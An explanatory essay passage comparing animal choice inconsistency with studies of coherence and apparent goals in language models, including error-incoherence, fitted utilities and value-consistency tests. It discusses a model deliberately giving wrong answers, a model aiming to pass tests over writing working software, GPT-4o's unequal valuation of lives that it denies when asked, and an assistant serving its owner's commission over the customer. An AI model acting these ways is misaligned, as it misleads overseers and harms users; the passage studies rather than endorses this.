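Even when its hunger doesn't change, an animal can have a good reason to prefer food A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed this with a model in which the foods available now affect what the animal can expect later, so a food it doesn't choose today may still protect it from bad luck in the future.

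Suppose a bird must eat at least three berries over two days to survive, and visits one bush each day. Bush A has one berry 90% of the time and two otherwise. Bush B has two berries 80% of the time and none otherwise. Bush C has three berries 40% of the time and none otherwise. The bird can reach only two of the bushes, and they are the same two on both days.

| Bushes within reach | Best first choice | Chance of survival | Chance if it starts with the other |
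| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A | 82% | 80% |
| B and C | B | 72% | 64% |
| C and A | C | 64% | 46% |

The bird chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although it is equally hungry each time and always does what gives it the best chance of survival. If A is the only alternative to B, a bird that starts with B and finds it empty will die, because neither A nor B can supply three berries on the second day. If C is within reach, the bird can try C after finding B empty and still has a 40% chance of surviving.

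The circle depends on tomorrow's bushes matching today's. If the bird found the same set of bushes tomorrow whichever pair it had today, each number of berries eaten today would give it a fixed chance of survival. It could then rank A, B and C by their average chances, and such a ranking can't be circular.

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) extended the argument to an animal that maximises its rate of food gain. Such an animal may break both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives because a food may soon disappear or a better one may return. Handling time also matters, because an animal busy with one food may miss another. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates this with fruits that take different amounts of time to handle.

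These models make the choices coherent by describing the outcomes more finely, as Maurice did with staying at home. Choosing A when B will be there tomorrow differs from choosing A when C will be there. The redescription is useful here because the model specifies beforehand which differences matter and how much. But the models show only that selection could favour circular choices, and those biologists have observed may have other causes. An experimenter could train animals with daily options that don't predict the next day's and see whether the circular choices disappear. If they persisted, the animals might still be following a rule that evolved where foods usually remain available.

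### What later experiments found

Later results are mixed. Hemingway (2021) lists decoy effects in frogs and fish as well as slime moulds. *How Bats React to the Decoy Effect* (Neuroscience News) reports that wild Jamaican fruit bats also changed their preferences when a decoy was available, unlike a related bat studied earlier. Bateson (2002) found no overall violation of transitivity or regularity in starlings, but did find a shift in how strongly each bird preferred its favourite to its second choice. Reid's 2023 review still cites only Latty and Beekman's original experiment for the slime mould's decoy effect, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

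Beekman and Latty report that individual ants also change their preferences when there is a decoy. But Nicolis and colleagues note that in some situations decoys don't affect whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new nest. They attribute this to the ants' weak feedback, since each scout leads nestmates to a site one at a time. So a colony can be more coherent than its members, much like Becker's crowd of random shoppers.

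*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, chose inconsistently in one study and consistently in another. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced this cycle to the way single sensory neurons respond to the smells; it did not come from pooling worms with different rankings. They had searched for doses that would produce the cycle, as Tversky searched for gambles that would produce one in people. But *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that the worms choose between bacteria as if maximising a utility function, by the GARP standard that economists apply to shoppers. How coherent the worm looks seems to depend heavily on the options the experimenter offers.

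### What feeding is for and what an animal wants

When biologists say what feeding is for, they mean its function, which is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Parental feeding in reed warblers has the function of raising their own young. But a warbler will feed a cuckoo chick in its nest, so the function isn't a reliable guide to what the bird is aiming at. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that many biologists still think organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. The "as if" matters here for the same reason as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

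An animal has a represented goal if something inside it stands for an outcome and helps it choose actions that lead to that outcome. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested for this by training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then making some of them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When those rats could press the lever again, but without getting pellets, they pressed it less than the other rats did. They had never learned that pressing led to illness, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. In later work, rats with much more training kept pressing anyway, as if from habit, though before the illness they would have looked just as keen on pellets as the rats with less training.

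The decoy experiments don't include a test like this, so they can't show whether a jay or a honeybee represents the food it is after. A violation of regularity doesn't show that the animal lacks such a representation.

The slime mould's feeding behaviour clearly has a function. Beekman and Latty describe an experiment with 35 diets in which moulds grew most densely on food with twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When offered eleven foods at once, they spread over several in proportions that supplied the mixture they needed. When the food was dilute, they covered more of it. These moulds kept promoting the same result as circumstances changed, so they have a goal in the behavioural sense used here.

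They may achieve this without representing it. In another experiment Reid describes, researchers compared ten rules that might explain how a mould divides its search between two directions. The rule that best explained its behaviour was that the mould explores each direction in proportion to the food it has already found there. Each part of the cell can follow that rule by responding to what it touches. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms* also describes decision-like behaviour in organisms without neurons. A mould may still have some kind of representation. After three cold, dry spells at regular intervals, it slows down when the fourth is due, even if the fourth never comes. Something in the cell must keep track of the time, but that is different from representing a result the mould is trying to achieve.

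The moulds' transitive choices between pairs of foods add little to the case for a goal of either kind. If each food attracts them with a certain strength, and they usually choose the one that attracts them more, their choices will be transitive. A kitchen balance ranks potatoes by weight just as consistently without having a goal. The shift caused by the third food is equally weak evidence against a goal, because the moulds still mostly avoided the 1% oatmeal, and the third food changed only how they traded off more food against less light.

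## Consistency and bias in language models

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can easily test a model for consistency because they can ask it the same question thousands of times and change a single word, which they can't do with an animal or a person. The results are hard to interpret, however, because the model learned from text written by people, including text in which people say what they want. It may therefore give consistent answers without wanting anything.

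### From messy people to messy machines

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases, which he called the hot mess theory. He pointed out that humans are the most intelligent creatures we know of, yet they change their aims and undermine their own plans. He used this to question the common fear that a very intelligent machine will pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, so single-mindedly that it does enormous harm. That fear assumes that more intelligent machines will also be more coherent. Grace had expected pressure towards coherence, because an agent that notices it is wasting something it wants has a reason to stop.

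*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a small survey he ran to test the idea. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, judged partly by how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. In every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

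The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Taken literally, the question about utility functions is trivial, because any behaviour fits some utility function. The raters presumably looked for a purpose they could recognise, and Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that this is harder with clever creatures. Crows, for example, may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that we don't understand.

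Even if the raters were right, their rankings are weak evidence about danger. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had ten employees, but adds that it is also more capable. The commenter also suggests that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, yet orcas would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans.

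### Splitting errors in two

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = (statistical bias)² + variance.

Statistical bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence":

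error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A model that makes the same mistakes every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. They interpret consistent errors as what we would expect from a system that pursues the wrong goal, and inconsistent errors as more like industrial accidents.

This measure needs a correct answer, so they used multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, programming problems that software can check, and safety questions with a desired response. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. They collected 30 answers to each multiple-choice question, three with each of ten random sets of sample questions.

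### A fixed habit with a perfect score

A model can score 0 without having any goal. Suppose a test has four options per question, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. We can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure its error by adding up the squared differences from the correct answer. This is the Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used. A correct choice has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2.

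| What the model does | (Statistical bias)² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first option | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberately picks the same wrong answer each time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberately picks a wrong answer at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Is right 99% of the time, otherwise picks one particular wrong answer | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

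A model that always picks the first option because of a cognitive bias and a model that deliberately picks the same wrong answer in pursuit of a goal both score 0 for incoherence. A model that deliberately varies its wrong answers scores higher, even though its goal stays the same.

Shuffling the options between attempts would expose the habit. The model would then give a different answer each time and score 0.5, like the random guesser, while the saboteur that always chooses the same wrong answer would still score 0. But shuffling wouldn't distinguish that saboteur from a model that gives the same wrong answer because it has learned something false. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change something else, such as whether the model gains anything from the wrong answer.

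### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The attempts with more reasoning than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than the rest, although they were about equally accurate. The same was true of programming attempts in which the model took more steps.

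This doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. A model that starts down an uncertain path may both reason for longer and be more likely to change its answer. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging helped much more. Averaging ten of a model's answers cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the statistical bias unchanged. However, an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

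The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The 2024 Llama 3 models did not follow that trend on the general-knowledge test. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

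Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but statistical bias fell faster with size than variance did. The researchers suggest that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

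### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a network too small to follow the path lacks the ability to reach the goal, rather than pursuing a different one. Its errors count as statistical bias, but they don't show what a capable system would aim for. The critique makes the same objection to the measure in general, since both a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

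According to the critique, a model can also score high while making very little error. In the table, the model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its chance of being right. (If it is right with probability p, its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its error is 2(1 − p).) A model could therefore become "more incoherent" by this measure just by improving. The score doesn't measure how often a model fails or how much harm its failures do.

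In a reply beneath the post, a commenter apparently from the paper's team agreed with some of these points. The commenter said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name, and that the paper did not cover how few errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", the term in the abstract quoted in the critique.

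Whether an agent's errors are related within an attempt matters a great deal when judging if it has goals. Suppose an agent settles on a different unwanted aim in each of ten attempts and pursues each one to the end. Its error-incoherence would be high because its errors would vary between attempts, but it would clearly be pursuing an aim within each attempt.

The new name therefore doesn't make the paper's broader conclusion any better supported. Hägele and colleagues still predict that AI systems will sometimes cause accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model moves through a vast space of possible states, and that almost none of the systems that could do so act as optimisers of a fixed goal. The critique replies, in a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of those systems produce grammatical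 English either, yet developers managed to train some that do.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important exception. They think the training objective in their tasks didn't differ meaningfully from what the developers wanted, but they worry that such a difference would come to dominate the errors of very capable models. For example, suppose developers reward a model for making tests pass when they want working software. As the model improves, it makes fewer random slips and gets better at passing the tests, so a larger share of its remaining failures will come from aiming to pass the tests.

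The programming experiments are also weak evidence about agents that work for much longer, because the model had at most an hour and 250 messages per problem. One commenter on the critique found it strange to suggest that models become less coherent as they improve, when AI companies are competing to build systems that stay on course for longer. Even according to the critique, the paper could fairly have reported that error-incoherence rises with the length of the task.

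### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Another way to look for goals is to ask a model which outcomes it prefers and check whether its answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models, including GPT-3.5 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

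They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x is one unit better than y on average and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The utilities describe the model's preferences well if they also predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them.

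These predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

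The open questions are better evidence than the low rate of circular preferences, because the model had to produce an answer in a new form. But the choices were still hypothetical. A model that had learned only what people say in such situations would also rank curing a child above receiving a parrot, in either question format.

Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that the models are parroting their training text, because the models' answers fit into a single structure. But the larger models' utilities resembled one another more closely than the smaller models' did, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If that text ranks most outcomes fairly consistently, imitating it well would produce orderly utilities too. In that case, the evidence favours a goal over random answering much more strongly than it favours a goal over imitation.

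Some of the regularities in language models' choices are distinctly human. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various larger sums up to five years later, its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting closely and exponential discounting badly. Larger models, whose preferences were more transitive, also fitted the hyperbolic curve better, and hyperbolic discounting can make choices inconsistent over time.

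*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also depart from the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. Like people, they are more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to estimate how much of one thing GPT-4o would trade for another. By their estimate, it valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States, but they note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. Like the bettors who chose one gamble and put a higher price on the other, it gives conflicting answers to two kinds of question. The exchange rate summarises only one set of answers, so fitting that set well doesn't make the rate the model's real valuation.

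The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the numbers inside a model as it read the outcome's description. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The numbers therefore contain information about the utilities, but that information could represent what the model is trying to bring about or only which answer is likely to come next. As with the poker player's thoughts, an observer has to know what a pattern represents before using it to identify a goal.

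### Option order, wording and character

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these versions. They also stayed similar when the questions followed long passages of unrelated computer code. This supports the results and rules out the simplest letter-based habits, such as always choosing the option labelled "A".

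The order of the options mattered for some pairs. When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it often chose the one labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks "A" then appears to choose each outcome half the time, just like an indifferent model that chooses at random.

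This is a sensible way to treat a habit that settles only close decisions, as the cafeteria display did for Joe. But an observer who sees only the combined figure can't tell a regular bias from noise. Keeping the two orders separate would show the difference.

A model's answers also depend on the character it plays. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as particular politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Changing one instruction was therefore enough to produce very different preferences. The helpful assistant that answers without such an instruction may be a more stable character, since developers train models to play it, but its consistent answers don't show that it is more than a character.

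According to Andrews, Wen (2025) gave models roles such as economist or biotechnology expert and found that they satisfied GARP less often. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed during each test. This makes the test fairer, but a consistent result then shows only that the model is consistent in that role. To learn what the model's choices promote across changed circumstances, we should vary the role too.

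*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) works with the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word. We can always turn the probabilities for a single question into utilities. If a model gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, for instance, A is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than B. Like Shah's made-to-order utility function, this number only redescribes the behaviour. The paper therefore treats rules such as transitivity as restrictions that a model's design doesn't guarantee it will satisfy. For completeness, it checks how much probability goes to words other than the available answers.

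### When a better option does worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote versions of each in seven steps from worst to best. For a medical treatment, the versions might range from easing one symptom to a complete cure.

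The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the ladders, had people review them, and dropped any whose order GPT-5.5 didn't reliably recognise, leaving 100. Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with each option listed first half the time. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better step less often than a worse one.

The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from the first half of 2026, and some older ones:

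| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. The inconsistency appeared when they compared each step separately with something else. Similarly, people in the scream experiment responded more strongly to a longer noise when they had just priced a shorter one.

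A single small dip is enough to fail this test, so Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether the steps helped predict choices they had left out of the analysis. The steps helped for about 95% of the ladders. So the models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to keep the steps in order. Noise seems unlikely to explain all the failures, because the models usually gave nearly the same answer on every repetition.

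The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answers "A" would choose each step exactly half the time, whatever the alternative. Its results would never go down, so it would pass every comparison. To guard against this, Ajayi and colleagues also measure how often choices clearly rise with the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but scored lowest on this second measure, at 58%, and its average results barely rose from the worst step to the best. Part of its high pass rate may come from choices that hardly respond to the improvements.

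Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. This counts against a general claim that models become coherent as they grow, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding about circles, which concerned a different rule and mostly older models. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

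Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of comparisons for ladders about life and species, but only 39% for ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from imitating many people who can contradict one another even if each is consistent.

### Training models to be coherent

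Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the standard von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms more directly. They found that language models often violate the axioms, but less so when they reason for longer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes a similar difference in choices between gambles. Models that wrote out their reasoning chose almost perfectly rationally, while those that answered immediately were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. GPT-3.5's near-perfect CCEI scores date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

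Longer reasoning goes with better compliance here but with more error-incoherence in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. Both results can be true, because a model can obey the axioms within each attempt and still give different answers across attempts. It can also make fewer errors while a larger share of the remaining ones are random. The comparisons also differ, since letting a model reason isn't the same as selecting the attempts in which it reasoned for an unusually long time.

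Andrews proposes using violations of consistency rules to train models. A developer could generate many artificial choices, measure how far a model's answers depart from a rule, and adjust the model to reduce the departure. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because the rules concern only how the answers fit together. This could have practical benefits, since Chadwick and colleagues (2025), whom Andrews cites, showed that traders could exploit models' circular preferences with money pumps.

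But Andrews stresses that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model's choices serve. Suppose two shopping assistants choose between phone contracts. One always picks the cheapest contract for the customer, and the other always picks the contract that pays its owner the highest commission. Both make transitive choices, so training against circular choices would change neither. The customer could tell them apart by seeing what they choose when the cheapest contract pays the lowest commission.

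Such training would also make consistency weaker evidence of goals. If developers reward models for obeying the axioms in artificial choices about groceries and pensions, a model may learn to answer such questions consistently whether or not it pursues goals elsewhere. An observer would learn more from choices that the training didn't cover, especially ones where the model has to take different actions to reach the same result.
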